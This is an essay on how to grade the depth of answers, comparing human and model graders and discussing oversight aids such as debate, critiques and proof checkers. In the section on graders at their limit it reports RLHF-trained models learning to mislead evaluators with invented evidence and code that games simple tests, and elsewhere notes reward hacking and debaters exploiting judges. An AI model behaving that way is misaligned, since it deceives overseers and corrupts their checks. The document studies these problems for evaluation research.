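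The models' agreement also depended on what they were rating. Their alpha for conciseness was 0.08, no better than the students' 0.11. DeepSeek's ratings averaged 0.44 points above the students' ratings, and Opus's averaged 0.54 points below.

People and models ranked the three prompts in the same order of quality. Model graders may therefore be reliable enough to compare the average output of two systems or prompts, even when their scores for single answers are unreliable. A shared bias would still distort the averages if it favoured one of the systems.

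By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the grades of three models that agree on thoroughness as closely as these did would give a reliability of about 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the three students. A project that chose its graders by reliability would choose the models, just as it would have chosen the social scientists to grade calculus. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may well share mistakes that averaging can't remove.

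Ma and colleagues found what looks like an even larger difference. They compared the two models' verdicts with those of two researchers on 30 pairs of proposals, using five criteria, for a total of 150 comparisons. The two models agreed with each other 82% of the time, and the two researchers 44%. Each model agreed with a researcher about 64% of the time on average, so by this measure both models would count as better than a second expert.

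Most of the gap comes from ties. One researcher called 30% to 83% of the pairs ties, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and the models called at most 17% ties. The researchers preferred opposite proposals in only 10% of comparisons, and the models in 6.7%.

These last two figures make the researchers' verdicts look more alike than they were, because a tie doesn't contradict any other verdict. The published percentages imply that when both researchers chose a winner, they chose opposite ones at least 19% of the time. For the models, the equivalent figure is 8% or 9%. The models probably agreed more than the researchers did, but by much less than 82% against 44% suggests. The models also had an advantage, because each of their verdicts combined two readings of the pair, one in each order. With only ten topics, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

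### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to change one thing in an answer and check whether the score changes as it should. The counterfactual pairs for length and jargon test features that shouldn't affect a depth score, but a full test also needs changes that should raise or lower it.

In the experiment on overclaiming by Chen and colleagues, the graders kept their verdict after nearly all edits to style but changed it after fewer than a third of the edits to substance. The verdict changed after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for instance from "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". The graders were therefore better at detecting an increase in a claim's scope than an increase in its certainty. This matters for grading depth too, because knowing how certain a conclusion is takes understanding.

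The best of the seven graders responded to 56.1% of the edits to substance and the worst to 9.3%. Most of them were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. This wide range is a reason to test the particular model a project plans to use.

Chen and colleagues found it hard to pad sentences without changing their meaning. The model that wrote the padding used phrases like "in practice" and "as is well known", each of which asserts something. In a first batch of 46 sentences, human annotators found that the padding had changed the strength of the claim in 67.4%. Revising the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected such phrases brought the figure down to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed too often about the padded sentences, so Chen and colleagues left them out of the results.

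A test for depth could start from the plain answer about salt.

| Change to the plain answer | What the depth score should do |
| --- | --- |
| Write "32 °F" instead of "0 °C" | Stay the same |
| Write "sodium chloride" instead of "salt" | Stay the same |
| Add that sodium chloride is an ionic compound | Stay the same |
| Delete "Salt dissolves in the water but not in the ice" | Fall |
| Replace the explanation with "Salt gives off heat as it dissolves" | Fall |
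| Add that sugar would also work, and why | Rise |

The third and sixth changes both make the answer longer, but only the sixth makes it deeper. If a grader raises its score for both, it is probably rewarding length or extra facts. If it doesn't lower its score for either the missing reason or the false one, it is not checking the explanation.

The project should first score the unchanged answer several times to see how much the score varies. It should then report the results for harmless and meaningful changes separately, because a grader whose scores vary randomly will appear to detect many of the meaningful ones. The score also has to move in the right direction, since a score that rises when someone deletes the central reason is worse than one that doesn't change.

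Someone who knows the subject must confirm how each change affects the answer. If a model does this instead, the test only measures whether two models agree. The test should also cover many questions, because a model may be accurate on the chemistry of road salt and still miss a false step in a less familiar subject.

### Using disagreement to find hard cases

A project can use disagreement between models to decide where to spend its experts' time. Nakamura and colleagues compared texts the three of them had agreed on with texts they had split on. For each text, they calculated 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that put it in the category. This is the chance that two models picked at random, possibly the same one twice, give different labels. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 7.5% for texts the people agreed on and 25% for texts they split on. On the less reliable tasks,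 the figures were 8.5% and 24%.

The models therefore disagreed about three times as often on texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model's disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error, because the text or the rules may be unclear. This seems right for grading depth too. When a model and an expert give very different scores, a second expert should read the answer without knowing which score came from the model.

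If a project has only two models, whether they agree on a single answer is a weak sign of whether people would. Even when people disagreed about a text, two randomly chosen models gave it the same label about three quarters of the time. The study also used yes-or-no questions about political texts, so the results may differ for grading depth.

Experts will still disagree about some answers after the project has clarified its rules. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on these answers. If 540 of 1,000 answers are clearly deep, 360 are clearly not and 100 are disputed, the share of deep answers is between 54% and 64%.

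Checking only the answers on which models disagree will miss any error they all make. If all the models give the false answer about heat a high score, no one will review it. Experts therefore also need to grade a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If one in 20 of those scores is badly wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

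## Checking depth scores against known differences and later outcomes

Comparing a grader's scores with experts' scores shows only whether the grader agrees with them. To find out whether the scores measure depth, a project has to compare them with something other than expert opinion, such as known differences in how well the people who wrote the answers understand the subject, or what later happens to the work.

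### Answers from people with different training

Suppose a project has a depth score from 0 to 5 for short explanations in chemistry. It could test the score by having three groups of 64 people answer the same three questions, in at most 100 words each: people who last studied chemistry at school, chemistry graduates, and researchers who work on freezing and solutions. If the score measures depth, the researchers should score highest on average and the people who stopped at school lowest. With groups of this size, the project has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups.

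All the writers need the same time limit and the same access to books and language models. The project then removes names and job details, corrects the spelling and prints every answer in the same format. A chemist checks that the editing hasn't changed what any answer claims. The graders shouldn't know that the writers come from three groups.

Style is harder to match across the three groups than length, so before any grading, the project can try to sort the answers into those groups using only word count, word length and the number of technical terms. If this sorts them as well as the depth score does, the experiment can't show that the score measures more than style.

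### Planted controls

Researchers usually use technical vocabulary, so a score that rewards it could put the three groups in the right order without measuring depth. To detect this, the project team can write answers whose style doesn't match their depth and hide them among the real ones. The table shows four such controls for the salt question, with invented average scores.

| | Plain words | Expert style |
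| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep | The plain answer about salt: 2.4 | The same mechanism in terms of chemical potential: 3.6 |
| Empty | "Salt melts ice because it stops the ice from staying frozen": 0.8 | The technical answer about salt: 2.8 |

On average, depth adds 1.2 points in this example and expert style adds 1.6. These graders respond to depth and would probably rank the three groups correctly. But they score the empty technical answer higher than the plain explanation, so the score fails this check.

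Each of the three questions has four controls of each kind, for a total of 48 hidden among 576 real answers. If five graders each score all 624 answers at one minute per answer, the grading takes 52 hours in total.

The project team should decide what counts as failure before seeing any scores. For instance, they could pair each of the 12 deep, plainly written controls with an empty one in expert style, and require the deep one to score higher in at least ten pairs. Random scores would pass about 2% of the time. The score should also fail if the graduates and researchers together score no higher than the people who stopped at school. It need not fail if the researchers score no higher than the graduates, since a good graduate can already explain why salt melts ice.

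### Two tests with real experts

Davies and colleagues used much of this design in their study of 40-word explanations of proof. As expected, the judges scored research mathematicians' answers higher than undergraduates'. The averages were 1.23 and −0.43 on the paired-comparison scale, a gap of 1.32 standard deviations. In a random pair with one answer from each group, the mathematician's would score higher about 83% of the time.

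This result is hard to interpret because the study had no planted controls. Of the mathematicians, 80% called proof an "argument" or used a similar term such as "chain of reasoning", compared with 21% of the undergraduates. No other feature the team coded was as closely related to the scores. A judge could therefore have separated the groups fairly well just by looking for the word "argument". The word may reflect a real difference in understanding, because an argument has to convince someone. Adding it to a few weak answers would have shown whether the judges were rewarding the word or the understanding behind it.

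The ten judges without advanced mathematics also scored all the answers, but the paper doesn't report how well their scores separated mathematicians from undergraduates. If they separated the two groups as well as the other judges did, that separation would be no evidence of mathematical judgement.

Job titles can also be a poor guide to who understands a subject. Collins (2016), in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a test of eight technical questions. Collins is a sociologist who has been immersed in gravitational-wave physics since 1972. Four physicists from that field marked the answers, giving 27 to three of their fellow specialists, 25 to Collins, 19 to three other physicists and 17 to two other sociologists. (Two sociologists who also marked the answers gave every group between 17 and 20, so they hardly distinguished the specialists from anyone else.)

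Collins, a sociologist, thus outscored trained physicists. The marks may still be right, since he could easily know more about gravitational waves than a physicist who works on something else. To avoid this ambiguity, a project can test the writers' understanding directly. After each writer explains how road salt works, the project could ask whether sugar or sand would also melt the ice. Writers who answer correctly should have higher depth scores on average.

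### Research ideas before and after execution

No one knows whether a new research idea is good until someone carries it out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers review proposals for new ways of prompting language models before any were carried out. Human experts wrote 49 of the proposals, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, produced another 49. A third set of 49 contained the system's ideas that the study's first author judged best.

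A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the human proposals from the model's were right only 50% of the time. The proposals still differed in length, averaging 902 words for the human ones and 1,186 for the model's.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than the experts' for novelty (5.64 against 4.84) and excitement (5.19 against 4.55). The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the model and 4.68 for the experts. The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot.

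Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random within that researcher's preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

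| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas at first scored higher than the experts' on all four measures, but later scored lower on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the model's scores fell more than the experts' did, because the difference in their declines was statistically significant on every measure.

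Part of the drop in the model's scores was probably luck. The 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, but the full sets of model ideas in the earlier study averaged only about 5.5, so new reviewers would probably have scored these 24 lower even if nobody had carried them out. Measured from the averages for the full sets, the drop was still about 1.4 points for the model's ideas and about 0.3 for the experts' ideas.

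Reviewers who see only a description of an idea have to guess whether the method will work, and several said their score assumed it would. They can also give credit for plans that are never carried out. One of the model's proposals promised to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model grader instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the experts' ideas did. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas.

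An idea's overall score before execution barely predicted its score afterward. The correlation was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas.

But those original scores were also very unreliable. Each expert idea had about 2.4 reviews. If reviewers' scores for the same idea had been unrelated, the ideas' average overall scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.22. The actual figure was 1.16, so there is no sign that the reviewers agreed about the experts' ideas, though they did agree somewhat about the model's. With ten reviewers per idea, the descriptions might have predicted more.

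*HindSight* (2026) proposes a check that needs fewer resources. A model generates ideas using only knowledge from before a certain date, and researchers compare them with papers published afterwards. But a deep idea that nobody happened to pursue would look like a failure.

### Review scores and citations

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, sent about 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports much the same result from a 2021 repeat of the experiment.

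Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

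Selection may partly explain the contrast between accepted and rejected papers, because it narrows the range of scores and so lowers correlations, much as it lowers kappa. If scores correlated at 0.25 with citations across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.13 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. With samples of this size, chance could explain the difference between these figures and the measured 0.05 and 0.22.

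Larger samples of accepted papers do show a weak relationship. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 for 4,920 papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and about 0.1 for recent NeurIPS papers. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 experiments on peer review and concludes that the process filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work.

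The 2014 reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. A depth score could likewise predict citations by measuring clarity rather than depth.

The result also depends on which outcome researchers choose. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured how disruptive papers later proved to be and found almost no relationship with their ICLR review scores. Selection can't fully explain the weak relationship, because 8,586 accepted papers and 13,716 rejected ones had almost the same average disruptiveness.

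### Two readings of the same grants

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The study compared grants from the same year and field, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something about the applications that the applicants' records didn't show. A depth score should pass a similar test by predicting outcomes better than the author's reputation does.

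Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

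These results are nearly the same, although they look contradictory. Grants in the original study averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, and squaring that gives 0.6% of the variation. The disagreement is about whether such a weak relationship is useful. It adds up to many citations over thousands of grants, but it hardly helps a committee choose between two good applications. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

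### What these checks can rule out

Citations measure use rather than depth, and people can use a dataset or software package thousands of times without learning why anything works. A deep paper in a small field may have few readers. Successful execution doesn't measure depth either, because a trick that nobody understands can beat every other method, and a deep idea can fail for lack of time or computing power. The result can also depend on when someone checks. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem would have passed until someone found the gap.

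A depth score that doesn't predict citations may therefore still measure depth. But a large study with a weak result can rule out a particular use of the scores. The grant data, for instance, rule out using small differences between good scores to pick the projects that other scientists will cite most.

Testing a depth score on groups with a known difference can produce evidence against the score. Suppose follow-up questions had shown that one group of 64 understood the subject much better than another group of 64, but both groups had the same average score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the project could rule out a larger gap in scores, which would be a serious problem for the score.

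Planted controls are the clearest test of graders, because an expert has already established which answers are empty. Passing rules out only the faults that the controls were designed to expose, so controls for jargon do not test for a preference for a confident tone. Five graders can score all 48 controls in about four hours of combined work, so a project should run them before it recruits 192 people to write answers.

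## Grading answers beyond the grader's own expertise

Planted controls work because an expert already knows which answers are empty, but some answers have no such expert available. A manager may have to grade a report on a statistical method they don't understand, and AI systems now write proofs that few people could follow. Scores from graders in this position mostly reflect how sophisticated an answer sounds, and training or selecting on those scores makes the error larger.

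### How selection enlarges the error

Suppose each answer's score is its depth plus its surface sophistication, or polish. Depth and polish are independent and normally distributed, and depth has a variance of 1. A developer has a model write 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Depth and polish contribute to the winner's lead over the mean in proportion to their variances. If depth has a variance of 1 and polish has a variance of 3, the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The winner then scores about 5 points above the mean, and depth accounts for only a quarter of that lead.

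| Variance of polish | Winner's lead in score | Part from depth | Part from polish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.8 |

Choosing from more answers makes the score more misleading. With a variance of 3, polish adds about 0.85 points to the winner's lead when the developer picks the better of two answers, and 5.8 points when the developer picks the best of 10,000. Adding more graders of the same kind wouldn't help, because the score in this example contains no random error.

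The winning answer is at least deeper than the average one. Training may not make answers deeper at all, because it changes what the model writes instead of choosing among answers it would have written anyway. If polish is easier to learn than depth, the model may learn little besides polish.

### Graders at their limit

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an early test in 2023 of how far web search can replace training in a field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with full access to the web. Guessing gives 25%, so they did about as well as someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The question writers deliberately made the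 answers hard to look up, so non-experts would probably do better on ordinary questions.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to win human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the training signal came from reward models. In the other, it wrote a program, and the signal was whether the code passed the two simplest available tests, because people checking code tend to write simple tests.

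People then judged the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passage questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each question. For the programs, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgements in error, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
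| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people approved its wrong answers much more often afterwards. In the first row, they ended up less accurate than chance, and the published figures imply that they also rejected more of the right answers.

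The trained models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to write programs that were hard to read. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often, so the scores used in the original training had caused the problem.

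These evaluators lacked time more than expertise. They had three minutes, while the average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The models were also small and from 2023. But a grader who has no time to check an answer relies on its appearance, much as a novice does.

Specialists can also fail to recognise a right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of them for an average of $2.33 each.

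The team had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, each of those answers proved to be right. They apparently rechecked only the answers that differed from theirs, so an answer would still be marked correct if a specialist and the model had made the same mistake.

A similar case appears in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which reports an audit of 98 physics questions on which a model's answers had been rejected. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. The audit found the benchmark at fault in 86 of the rejections, the grader in 4 and the model in 8.

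In both cases, a mismatch with an answer key gave someone a reason to look again. Depth scores have no answer key, so a wrong score gives no such warning. But the physicists recognised their errors once something pointed to them. Checking an objection is often easier than finding it, and most aids researchers have proposed for graders depend on this.

### Debate between models

In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either model decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people.

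Suppose two models disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation, and the judge can check only one step. One model states the result after step 500. If the other model disputes that result, they must disagree about a step in the first half, and otherwise about one in the second. They keep halving the disputed part, and after about ten rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. More generally, *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof by Irving and colleagues that, if both models argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

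Real debaters don't argue perfectly, so a model might defend a false answer with an argument so long and tangled that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the faulty step. Depth adds another difficulty, because a dispute about it may not come down to one step. A judge can check the claim that "cryoscopic depression" is only a name for the effect by looking the term up, but no single step settles whether a proof introduces an idea that will matter elsewhere.

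*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments with debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long passages. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when only the debaters could see the passage, probably because the debaters could quote from it. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than alone.

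Advice from a single model can be worse than no advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. The experimenters made the advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time, so stronger advisers made the judges less accurate.

Carro and colleagues ran their own test on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated itself over pairs of claims, one true and one false. Participants chose a claim, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

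The rise is weak evidence that the debate helped judges find the right answer. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. Guessing at random would give about 46 right answers, so 53 could easily be luck. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject, so part of the rise could come from people losing confidence in a wrong answer and guessing. Combining judges by weighted voting gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

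Another part of the study came closer to measuring understanding. After reading a debate about one claim, some participants answered a question about a related claim. People who had learned how the subject works should do better on both. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of transfer, although Carro and colleagues describe it as a benefit that transfers.

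Debate did not reliably help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Training models through debate looks more promising. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. In another, debaters trained against a weaker model became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

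Models can also work together to resolve their disagreement instead of each arguing to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger levels of judge. A grader working beyond their expertise resembles the weakest judges, so the method may suit them. But two models can agree on a mistake they share, and a judge who sees only their consensus has no reason to question it.

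None of these experiments asked judges which answer was deeper. Debate could still help with that, because an opponent could point out that the technical answer about salt gives no mechanism. But the answer's defender could reply with more true statements about chemistry, which might impress a judge who knows no chemistry.

### Written critiques

Most of the benefit of debate may come from the first objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming problems and logic puzzles and a second model agree or disagree with each solution and give reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They scored this judge with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

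In three of five combinations of models, this score was 7 to 16 points higher when the judges heard from the critic as well as the solver. The judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read, treating the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests testing whether a critic is better than the grader at spotting wrong solutions and making the grader check each objection.

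Elasky and colleagues also cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes included invented flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so the better critiques may not offset the added difficulty of finding flaws in those answers.

Critiques can help graders judge depth when the faults they point out are easy to confirm. If a critic objects that table salt absorbs heat as it dissolves, a grader who knows no chemistry can stir salt into a glass of water and watch a thermometer. But if the critic objects that an explanation leaves out the most important idea, the grader has to know the subject to tell whether that idea matters. Merit is even harder to confirm, because a critic who finds nothing wrong with an answer hasn't shown that it is deep.

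In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors aren't independent.

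### Splitting an answer into checkable parts

A grader who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. This idea goes back at least to 2018, when Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes that method as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks facts for a model grader. The system divides an answer into single factual claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and looks it up on the web. The grader then uses the results to choose between two answers. The researchers tested the system on pairs of long factual answers, with errors they had put into one answer of each pair.

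With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the accurate answer 63% of the time alone and 81% of the time with a fact-checking system. With a longer prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, it reached 78% alone and 80% with the system, so the better prompt alone achieved most of the gain. Non-expert human annotators picked the right answer 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

Fact-checking would catch the false answer about salt giving off heat, but it wouldn't distinguish the plain answer from the technical one, because every claim in both is true. Those two answers differ in how their claims connect, which is hard to judge when graders check each claim separately. The physicians who graded medical answers sentence by sentence had the same difficulty judging relevance.

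Topic-specific questions, such as whether the reason an answer gives would also apply to sugar, would be more useful for grading depth. A careful reader with a dictionary could probably answer them, but an expert has to write them. If a model writes them, it may leave out whatever is beyond its expertise.

### Running the code and checking the proof

Findeis and colleagues got their largest gains by letting the grader run programs. Each pair in their difficult coding test had a correct existing solution and an incorrect one by GPT-4. Without the tool, the model graders picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance, probably because they were biased toward GPT-4's style. With the tool, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 31% to 71%, and that of GPT-4o with the longer prompt rose from 38% to 72%.

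With tools, the graders' performance fell by up to 9% on easy programming tasks, which they already judged well. On hard school mathematics, the graders with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o did better with the longer prompt and no tools. Tools did help on a second set of mathematics problems. These graders are old models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

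Findeis and colleagues point out that a grader who checks only whether an answer is correct can miss what makes an answer excellent. Chandra and colleagues' physics problems show how large that difference can be. Every answer had to be a number, so the team could score the answers without a model grader. Someone who knows no physics can check whether two numbers match, but can't judge the reasoning that way. The team says the problems apply known techniques to slightly new cases and don't require great originality.

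Mathematics has the strongest tool, the proof checker. An author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended, but that is usually far easier than following the proof. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, among the problems AI agents have solved. OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution.

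Someone who can't follow any of a checked proof can still know that the theorem is true, but not whether the proof contains an idea worth learning. This is why Tao and the other Fields medallists who signed the declaration of September 2026 call solving problems only a proxy for understanding. They write that a famous solution used to start a long process in which mathematicians discussed and simplified the proof, worked out its new methods and eventually taught them from textbooks. They fear that companies which announce solutions quickly will leave this work undone.

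Other mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so machine-checked proofs simply give them more to build on. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded output as well.

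In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) denies that understanding is the main goal for everyone. He argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems. As an example, he describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but discovered what happens when you repeatedly take differences between successive powers. Because he had found this himself, he understood the subject much better when he later met it at school.

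### Testing depth by what readers can do next

If understanding helps people solve problems, a project can test an answer's depth indirectly by checking whether people who read it can solve problems they couldn't before. The declaration supports this, since it describes mathematical ideas that eventually became tools for the whole population.

For the salt question, a project could take people who don't know why salt melts ice and give each of them the plain answer, the technical answer or an unrelated text, chosen at random. It would then ask questions that neither answer covers:

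- Would sugar melt the ice?
- Would sand?
- Does salty water boil at a higher or a lower temperature than pure water?

Readers of the plain answer can work out that sugar works for the same reason as salt and that sand fails because it doesn't dissolve. They can also work out that salt water has to get hotter before it boils, because the salt stays behind when water turns to steam and fewer water molecules escape. The technical answer is little help to readers who don't already know what "colligative" means. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other answer a question correctly, the project needs about 93 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

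The grader of this test doesn't have to judge depth and needs very little chemistry, because experiments with a freezer, a stove and a thermometer can provide the correct answers. The test is also faster than waiting for citations, and random assignment rules out the author's reputation as an explanation for the results.

The same design could work for a proof that no available grader can follow. One copy of a model gets the full proof and a set of related unsolved problems. Another copy gets the same problems and is told only that the theorem is true. A proof checker marks their attempts. If the first copy solves more problems over many attempts, the proof contains something reusable besides the truth of the theorem. The theorem has to be newer than the model's training data. Success would also show only that the idea is useful to a model, which may not satisfy someone who cares about human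 understanding. Mathematicians from a neighbouring field could take the test instead, but they would need much longer.

Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem would have done well on a test of whether other mathematicians could use its main idea, but a proof checker would have rejected it. A project should therefore run both checks.

The test also has weaknesses. It measures how much an answer helps particular readers, so a deep answer will look shallow if it is badly explained or too advanced for them. People can also use a tool without understanding it, as in Nguyen's example of satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their location without expertise. A formula can likewise help readers solve many problems of one kind, so the test must include some problems the formula doesn't cover. If developers train a model on the results, it may learn to pack its answers with facts likely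 to come up in the problems, so the project will have to keep writing new problems and keep them secret.

The test also can't measure whether the writer of an answer has asked a good question. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are weakest at this. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new physics problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. The team couldn't quantify this and accepts that other physicists may have had different experiences.

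In subjects such as history or philosophy, often nobody can check an answer to a new problem. If the graders also can't follow the answer, they should mark it "cannot judge".
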